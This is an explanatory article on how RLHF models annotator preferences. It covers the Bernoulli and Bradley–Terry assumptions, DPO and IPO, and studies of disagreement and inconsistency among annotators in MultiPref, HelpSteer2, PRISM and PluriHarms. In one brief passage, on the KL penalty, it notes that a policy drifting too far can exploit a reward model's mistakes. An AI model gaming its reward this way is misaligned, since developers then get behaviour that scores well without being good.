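# Where the Bernoulli preference model fails for real annotator populations

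## The assumption of one preference probability for each pair

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person called an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Thousands of these picks are used to train a reward model, which scores answers, and the scores then guide the language model's training. Theories of this process usually assume that each pair of answers has one fixed probability that the first beats the second, and that each recorded pick is a coin flip with that probability. Real annotators differ from one another, sometimes contradict themselves and sometimes have no opinion. The assumption combines several claims, one of which is safe to make, so how much this behaviour matters depends on the claim in question.

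### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, this comparison is reduced to a triple of the prompt x, the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l, which doesn't record who the annotator was or how strongly they felt.

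The standard pipeline has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Next they have it produce several answers to each prompt, ask annotators to compare them, and train the reward model on the results. The reward model is often a pretrained language model too, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). In the third stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy and written π, to maximise

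E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually the model from the first stage. The parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits drift because a policy that moves too far from π_ref can find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers repeat the three stages in production, updating both the preference data and the reward models.

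Preference datasets use comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or give calibrated scores.

By 2026, human comparisons cover less of training than they used to. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer or run the tests, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. It reserves learned reward models for work such as open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes the same distinction. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, according to its *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic has since added documents about the values it wants Claude to hold and a wider range of training environments.

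Developers still use human comparisons, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data as part of the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Old labels can also shape new models indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, collected no new annotations for its RLHF stage. It took 75,815 prompts from the public dataset HH-RLHF and scored every answer with an existing open reward model. If that reward model was built on a wrong interpretation of its training labels, the error carries over to the new policy.

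Developers also use pairwise votes for evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) ranks its models using votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and gives the 31-billion-parameter version an Elo score of 1451, plus or minus 8. An Elo score reduces a crowd's votes to one number, much as a reward model does.

### What the probability means, and why one label is always Bernoulli

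Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the definition that matters here. The preference probability of answer y over answer y' for prompt x is

p*(y ≻ y' | x) = E_h[ I{h prefers y to y' given x} ]

Here h is a person, E_h is the average over people, and the indicator I{…} equals 1 if that person prefers y and 0 otherwise. So p* is the share of people who prefer y. If p* = 0.7, seventy people in a hundred prefer y, and the only randomness is in which person the developer asks. Each recorded label is then a Bernoulli draw, which is 1 with probability p* and 0 otherwise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) remark in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the field has "(unconsciously)" used this assumption about labels as the backbone of its preference and reward models.

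Nothing in the definition requires people to agree. To allow for people who waver, let q_h be the chance that person h picks y when asked. It is 0 or 1 for someone with a settled view and lies in between for someone who might go either way. Choose one person at random, ask once, and write Z = 1 if they pick y. Then

P(Z = 1) = E_h[q_h]

If every annotator has a fixed preference, this probability is exactly p*, and if some waver, it is the natural extension of p*. Z can only be 0 or 1, so it is Bernoulli and its mean determines its whole distribution. A mixture of Bernoulli variables is therefore itself Bernoulli, whether the annotators are nearly identical or split into opposing camps.

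Three invented populations make the point concrete. The last column assumes that a waverer decides afresh each time.

| Population | Chance that a random person picks y | Variance of that one label | Part of the variance that lies between people | Chance that one person, asked twice, gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always pick y, 30% never do | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Half pick y with probability 0.9, half with 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
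| Everyone picks y with probability 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.58 |

With one label per person, we cannot distinguish the populations, however much data we collect on this pair. We can estimate only the total variance, which is p*(1 − p*) in every row. That total is the sum of Var(q_h), which comes from stable differences between people, and E_h[q_h(1 − q_h)], which comes from each person's own inconsistency.

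Disagreement among annotators does not by itself make the Bernoulli model wrong. If a developer draws a thousand people independently and asks each of them once, the number who pick y follows a binomial distribution exactly. With p* = 0.7, the observed share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points in all three populations.

### The assumptions that can fail

The usual training loss treats labels as independent, as if each came from a new random person. But a real annotator may give hundreds of labels, and someone who dislikes long answers will dislike them in pair after pair. If the number of labels people give is unrelated to their preferences, the labels still average out to the right p* over repeated samples of annotators, but the estimate is less precise. Ten thousand labels from fifty people contain less information about a population than ten thousand labels from ten thousand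 people. In the extreme case in the table's first row, asking one person the same question a thousand times adds nothing to the first answer.

Azar and colleagues say only that h ranges over "humans", which is reasonable in a theory paper. In practice, h comes from an annotator pool, such as the workers on a data-labelling platform, while other people use the finished model. Suppose 70% of the pool prefers the shorter of two answers, but only 40% of the eventual users do. Every label is a valid Bernoulli draw, but collecting more labels moves the estimate toward 0.7 rather than the users' 0.4. Nobody can detect this gap from the pool's labels alone.

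Many researchers also read a p* of 0.7 as a fact about the answers: y is really better, and 30% of annotators got it wrong. On that reading disagreement is noise around a shared judgement, and the sensible response is to filter out suspect labels or make the loss less sensitive to them. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite work that puts "preference noise" above 20% in many datasets, but they also point out that preference data typically have no "true label", since annotators may legitimately want different things. Carelessness does exist, and they model it separately. In their account an annotator who is paying attention picks y with probability p, and one who is not flips a fair coin. If a share c of the labels gets proper attention, then

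P(Z = 1) = c p + (1 − c)/2

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, p* is 0.82. It is also 0.82 in a fully attentive population where 18% sincerely prefer the other answer. Cleaning the data is the right remedy for carelessness, but it deletes a minority's opinions when the disagreement is sincere. A developer cannot tell from p* alone which case applies. Measuring how often annotators disagree, and over what, helps to distinguish them.

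The indicator in the definition is 0 both when h prefers y' and when h finds the answers equally good. Taken literally, then, p*(y ≻ y' | x) and p*(y' ≻ y | x) need not add up to 1. If 40% of people prefer y, 20% prefer y' and 40% are indifferent, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. A forced choice, meaning a question format that allows no tie or abstention, makes the recorded shares add up to 1. The share for y can then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on how indifferent people break the tie, and is 0.6 if they do so at random. The label is still Bernoulli, but its probability reflects both what people prefer and how they answer when they have no preference.

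### One score per answer: the Bradley–Terry model

All of this concerns a single pair. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, and for that it needs some rule connecting one pair to another. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a scalar score r(x, y) such that

p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns a score difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73 and a difference of 2 about 0.88. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimising the loss

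L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ]

where the average runs over the recorded triples. The loss is large when the loser outscores the winner and close to zero when the winner is far ahead. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so only score differences are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind could determine them.

Bradley–Terry adds an assumption that the Bernoulli model does not need. With only two answers to a prompt, it rules out only probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, since some score difference will match any probability in between. With three answers, it also restricts how the pairwise probabilities relate to each other. If 70% of people prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, so 84.5% must prefer a to c. The Bernoulli model allows any share, including 30%, in which case majorities would prefer a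 to b, b to c, and c to a. With ten answers, Bradley–Terry has only nine free score differences to fit 45 pairwise probabilities.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) distinguish preference probabilities from Bradley–Terry scores. The preference probability exists for any dataset of comparisons, however the labels arose. Bradley–Terry scores reproduce it only if each answer y to a prompt x has a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of y beating y' always equal h(x, y)/h(x, y'). If such numbers exist and the reward model is flexible enough, unlimited independent data recover the true probabilities for the pairs being compared. If they don't, Pukdee and colleagues prove that training produces the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by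 how often it appears in the data. Two developers could therefore sample the same population, choose different pairs to show, and end up with different scores. A population that mixes groups with different tastes generally breaks the condition, even if each group satisfies it separately.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the policy has become to give answer y. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model as much as RLHF does, and when that model holds, the two methods have the same optimal policy.

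Azar and colleagues' identity preference optimisation (IPO) does not rely on Bradley–Terry. It maximises the average probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from the model that generated the data, minus the usual KL penalty. In practice, it fits the policy's log-ratios to the recorded 0s and 1s by squared error. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) likewise classes DPO under Bradley–Terry and IPO under a squared margin.

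The choice matters most when each pair has few labels. If p* = 0.8 and three people label the pair, all three pick y about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and the observed share is then 1. No finite score difference gives a Bradley–Terry probability of 1, so DPO's optimum on such data gives the losing answer zero probability however large the penalty τ, even though a fifth of people prefer it. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF mostly avoids this because reward models underfit in practice, which keeps their scores finite. IPO's target is itself finite, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. But IPO removes only the assumption that one score per answer can reproduce every pairwise probability. Its p* is still an average over whoever did the labelling, so a pool that differs from the users skews its results as it does DPO's.

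## How often annotators disagree, and about what

Measuring disagreement requires several labels on the same pair, and most preference datasets have only one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares datasets and lists HH-RLHF and PRISM as having a single annotator per prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studies two exceptions, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both datasets had been released with only combined labels, until Zhang, Wang and colleagues published the individual ones.

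### Two datasets with several labels per pair

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and either called it a tie or said which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each. These annotators read both answers but scored the helpfulness of each separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get preferences, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

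A pair counts as diverging here if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs meet this definition. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so anyone who trained on it used data with less disagreement than the annotators recruited by Scale AI had expressed.

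These rates depend partly on how many people label each pair. If 80% of people preferred the same answer in every pair, with no ties, four annotators would split on 59% of pairs and three annotators on 48%. So a rate of 39% doesn't mean that 39% of pairs are controversial and the rest are settled.

Cohen's kappa is a better guide, because it compares disagreement with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

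D_observed is the average disagreement between two annotators of the same pair, and D_chance is what the average would be if their labels were shuffled across pairs. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when disagreement is at the chance level. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a weighted version that squares the distance between two ratings, so on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", opposite extremes count sixteen times as much as neighbouring ratings. They report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means disagreement was 73% and 61% of the chance level, respectively.

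For two-way labels with the answers in random order, a kappa of 0.268 is what you'd get if 76% of people preferred the same answer in each pair, and 0.389 corresponds to 81%. Both values are compatible with the Bernoulli model, which allows any p*. But they mean that p* is often far from 0 and 1, so it matters what the minority's labels represent.

### What they disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

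| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
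| What the model says it can't do | 4% | 4% |

Two annotators can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider over 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 example, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command.

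Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they agreed on the causes. Their kappas, which count only identical lists of causes as agreement, were 0.59 and 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gives partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. These values indicate moderate agreement. With only 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a standard error of 5 to 7 percentage points. The ranking of the most common causes is believable, but the smaller percentages are rough.

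The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals cause so many disagreements there and so few in HelpSteer2.

People also disagree when they describe what they want in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the instructions that 1,500 PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some participants meant sourced claims, others expert consensus and others a willingness to state unpopular views. Human-like behaviour came up in 15% of responses, of which 57% asked for it and 33% rejected it. Guardrails came up in 11%, of which 65% were in favour and 23% against. The coding required judgement, and two human coders reached a kappa of only 0.49.

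### Experts and crowdworkers

If disagreement reflects taste, the labels depend on who is hired. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses this split to compare the two pools.

Each pool has only two people, so it often has no majority; the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. The pools chose opposite winners on between 2.5% and 29.8% of pairs, depending on how these deadlocks are broken. Jha's main analysis avoids the problem by keeping only the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs, and in the other disagreements one pool called a tie.

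Jha treats 9.2% as a floor because pairs on which both pools are unanimous are the easier ones. But differences between experts and crowd workers may not explain all of these reversals. Suppose four people from a single population label a pair, each with an 82% chance of picking answer A, and we split them at random into two teams of two. When both teams are unanimous, they will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Shuffling the expert and crowd tags within each pair would show how many reversals to expect by chance, but Jha doesn't report that baseline.

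The same paper has better evidence that the pools really differ. If expert and crowd labels had the same distribution, a language model judge should agree with each pool equally often. All three open-weight judges that Jha tried agreed more often with the crowd, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Jha doesn't know why. The pools may want different things, or one may use ties differently or be less consistent.

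Despite these disagreements, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels put the six models that wrote the answers in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, a benchmark with human votes on six other models. The benchmark's authors and its recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 sets of votes where each group was unanimous, but both groups' votes again gave the same ranking.

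Both results can hold because a model's rank depends on its win rate over thousands of comparisons, and the wins it loses through some reversals can be offset by wins it gains through others. If switching pools reverses 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons, 50 in its favour and 42 against, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. In MultiPref, the shifts in win rate ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

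Two neighbouring models swap places when the difference between their shifts is bigger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. MultiPref's best and worst models are about 20 points apart. Six models spread evenly over that range would be 4 points apart, and the chance that at least one neighbouring pair swaps is 28%. Ten models would be 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would then have about a 20% chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one does is 86%, rising to over 99.9% with twenty models.

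This extrapolation assumes that the shifts are roughly Gaussian, independent across models, and as large for new models as for the six that Jha measured. It also assumes even spacing, but models on real leaderboards are closer together, which makes swaps more likely. As a check, Jha resampled the real MultiPref pairs and again got 28% for six models. But the gaps between those six models are uneven, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the formula gives the 0.8-point pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. Applied to all five gaps, the formula gives about 60%, compared with 28% from resampling, so it may overstate the risk. Even if each neighbouring pair's chance of swapping were half of what Jha calculates, a ten-model ranking would still change about 60% of the time.

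A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the model would learn the same thing from either pool. Jha conjectures that the choice of pool affects reward models, but didn't train one. Outsiders mostly can't check which pool a commercial model's labels came from. Major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites.

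### Countries, languages and demographic groups

Model rankings also change with voters' country, language and age. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to two anonymous models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

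*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) found that model rankings varied by region. Relative to the overall ranking of 21 models, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since the paper also found that rankings from samples of 100 people vary a lot. The regional labels also overstate coverage, since the African participants came from one country, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

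In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn language groups favoured opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. These extreme cases don't show how often language groups disagree about a typical pair.

All three studies let people write their own prompts, which makes the differences hard to interpret. A model might do badly with Polish speakers because it writes poor Polish, not because Polish speakers have different tastes. Kirk and colleagues compared people who had asked essentially the same thing, including seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists, and still found differences between people.

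*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) controlled for this by having all 1,095 participants, from the US and Germany, rate answers from one common set, written in response to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did. The percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they aren't points on the five-point scale.

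But people in the same group also disagreed with each other, so group membership doesn't explain most of the variation in ratings. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity separately among women, men, liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants, and found Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

Other studies find weaker demographic effects:

- *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets. In one about safety, with 123 annotations per item, alpha was only 0.24 and yet demographics barely predicted the ratings. In one about toxicity, with a similar alpha of 0.27, they predicted ratings well, especially age.
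- *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that a participant's country helped to predict their choices about social norms, while the effects of age and gender were small and not significant. People agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country.
- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had ten annotators choose the better action in each scenario, and found similar average tendencies in every demographic group. Most of the annotators lived in the US or UK. Similar averages can also hide disagreement about particular scenarios.

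The broadest evidence on countries comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who surveyed 15,000 people recruited by YouGov in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers to each. The researchers wrote or selected three of the answers to express different values, such as traditional against secular ones, or personal autonomy against security. In every country, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Hiring a few people from each country would therefore not capture the disagreement within it.

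The survey also shows that a dataset can miss disagreement when its answers don't vary enough. When the researchers sampled four answers from a single model in the ordinary way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer leaning towards traditional values, or none leaning towards security. Annotators can't reveal a disagreement about religion if all four answers are secular. The 39% and 24% from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 therefore measure disagreement only about the answers that models wrote. People may disagree more about answers that models rarely write.

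### How much of it is careless error

Even if these numbers are accurate, most of the disagreement could come from careless work. Annotators have an incentive to finish quickly, and someone who skims two long answers may pick almost at random.

The taxonomy in *Diverging Preferences* can't rule this out by itself. Its "errors" category covers mistakes in the models' answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, but it has no category for annotators who weren't paying attention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also looked for causes only in pairs where people disagreed. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any split, including an accidental one. Labelling the same features in pairs where everyone agreed would have provided a useful comparison.

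A stronger argument against the sceptic is that carelessness would have to be very common to explain the measured disagreement. Suppose all attentive annotators agree perfectly, and everyone else chooses ratings at random, in proportion to how common each rating is. If a share c of labels is attentive, two labels on the same pair are both attentive with probability c², and kappa equals c². Under this model, 48% of MultiPref's labels and 38% of HelpSteer2's would have to be random to produce the measured kappas. That seems far too many, particularly since half of MultiPref's labels came from screened experts. Petrova and colleagues removed fewer than 1.6% of their participants for low effort, though their filter caught only obvious cases such as one-word messages.

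Random answers also can't explain why groups favour opposite models, because they pull a preference probability towards 0.5 but never past it. If older people were only less attentive than younger ones, the models' win rates among older people would be closer together, but the models would stay in the same order apart from sampling noise. When a model ranks first with one age group and tenth with another, the difference needs another explanation, such as taste or the different prompts the groups wrote.

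Not all mistakes are random. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which the participant had chosen the answer with the most errors. People who can't easily check a claim may all choose the same confident but wrong answer, and hiring more of them won't average out the error. Labels may also depend on when they are given. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that labels vary with the conditions under which people work, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents single annotators giving conflicting scores on similar prompts.

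So carelessness probably doesn't account for most of the disagreement, but nobody can calculate its exact share from datasets in which each person judges each comparison only once. A developer has to give the same person the same comparison again to separate settled preferences from passing ones.

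## When one annotator answers the same question differently

People often change their answer when researchers show them the same comparison twice. The Bernoulli model can still hold, since the preference probability can average over people whose answers vary. But while the effects of some causes cancel out over many labels, others bias the labels in one direction.

### Why an answer can change

The simplest explanation is that the annotator has a stable preference but makes random errors, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, build a training method on this idea. In their model, a person first forms a preference that follows Bradley–Terry, and outside factors then flip the recorded label with a probability that depends on the pair. The method tries to recover the original preference.

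Many psychologists doubt that people always have a stored preference to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate both. They also choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". A constructed preference reflects some of what a person cares about, but it may change if the question is asked differently.

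Some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues recount his 1964 finding that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave months later. Later researchers found that survey results changed dramatically when people could say "I don't know". Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than judging an abstract policy. They expect non-attitudes mainly where the question is abstract or unfamiliar, or where the answers contain nothing people care about.

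Repeating a question can't show whether annotators interpret it the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. If each is consistent, all three will pass a repeat test. Psychologists call such differences in interpretation measurement non-invariance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes a similar problem with written principles, which annotators rank differently when they conflict. In its example, annotators' preference for an answer that sends a tired user to the doctor depends on how much weight they give to referring people to experts. Interviewing annotators about how they understood the task can uncover such differences. If the instructions caused them, the developer should rewrite the instructions before concluding that people want different things.

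### Repeating a comparison

The most direct evidence on pairwise choices comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on their personal details. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

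If we ignore ties, someone who picks their usual favourite with probability q will agree with themselves on a repeated question with probability q² + (1 − q)². A self-agreement rate of 68% corresponds to q = 0.8. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a figure of 63% for agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF labels. The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison, but the two rates are close enough to suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between people could come from individuals answering inconsistently.

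The sample has only 75 comparisons, so the 68% has a standard error of at least 5 points, and the gap between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may have moved to a tie rather than to the opposite answer.

Wu tested how firmly people hold a preference seconds after expressing it. Fifty online workers each made 20 choices between HH-RLHF answers. For four of those choices, the page where they explained their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but then praised the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

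Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it fits the idea that people construct their reasons as they go. But it doesn't show that participants would have chosen differently if asked again. Some participants also noticed more than they reported, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

Layout can affect choices too. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), every expert making aesthetic comparisons favoured the option labelled A, with win rates between 53% and 70%. That could be an order effect, or the A options may have been better.

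The wording of the question can also change an annotator's answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short stretches of play in a driving game, where one stretch might earn more points while the other involved better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the standard the researchers intended, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for chatbot answers.

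### Contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for larger numbers of contradictions in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, neither of which was designed for repeat tests. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them.

Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning, then paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. The similarity had to be at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences within a person. People were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

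Both rates include differences that aren't contradictions. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, people gave different scores to different answers.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one of the four, one prompt asks about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other asks about gaining the trust of teenagers. Such differences are partly by design, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them.

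Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in their robustness checks, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, rather than from the 683 pairs behind the 19.9%. If that pool also includes different answers to the same prompt, the median is weak evidence of how often a typical annotator contradicts themselves.

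The stricter test used 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues classified each case using criteria that included the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

| Classification | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
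|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the answer | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 |

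The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% is a share of contradictions and doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what people could care about. They treated greetings as content that gives no basis for a preference, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

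Some of the 44 may be pairs of answers shown together rather than repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model at once. For a message like "thank you", those answers could easily be identical. A person who gave one 100 and the other 50 may have assumed that the task required a winner.

These results are also hard to convert into an error rate for pairwise labels. PRISM participants rated answers with a slider that didn't show them the number, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings. Someone in a harsher mood might rate both answers 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

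### When wavering is a weak preference

A defender of the standard model can accept that people waver and still treat their choices as preferences. Random-utility models, which economists use widely, assume that each option has a stable value to a person plus a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever total is higher. Under a standard assumption about the random parts,

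P(person picks A) = σ(u_A − u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the stable values. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to one person. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, u_A − u_B is ln 3, or about 1.1. They have a real but weak preference for A, and a developer who discarded their choices as unreliable would lose it. Keeping only the "much better" choices, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when testing its reward model, gives clearer labels but removes the weak preferences that this model is meant to capture.

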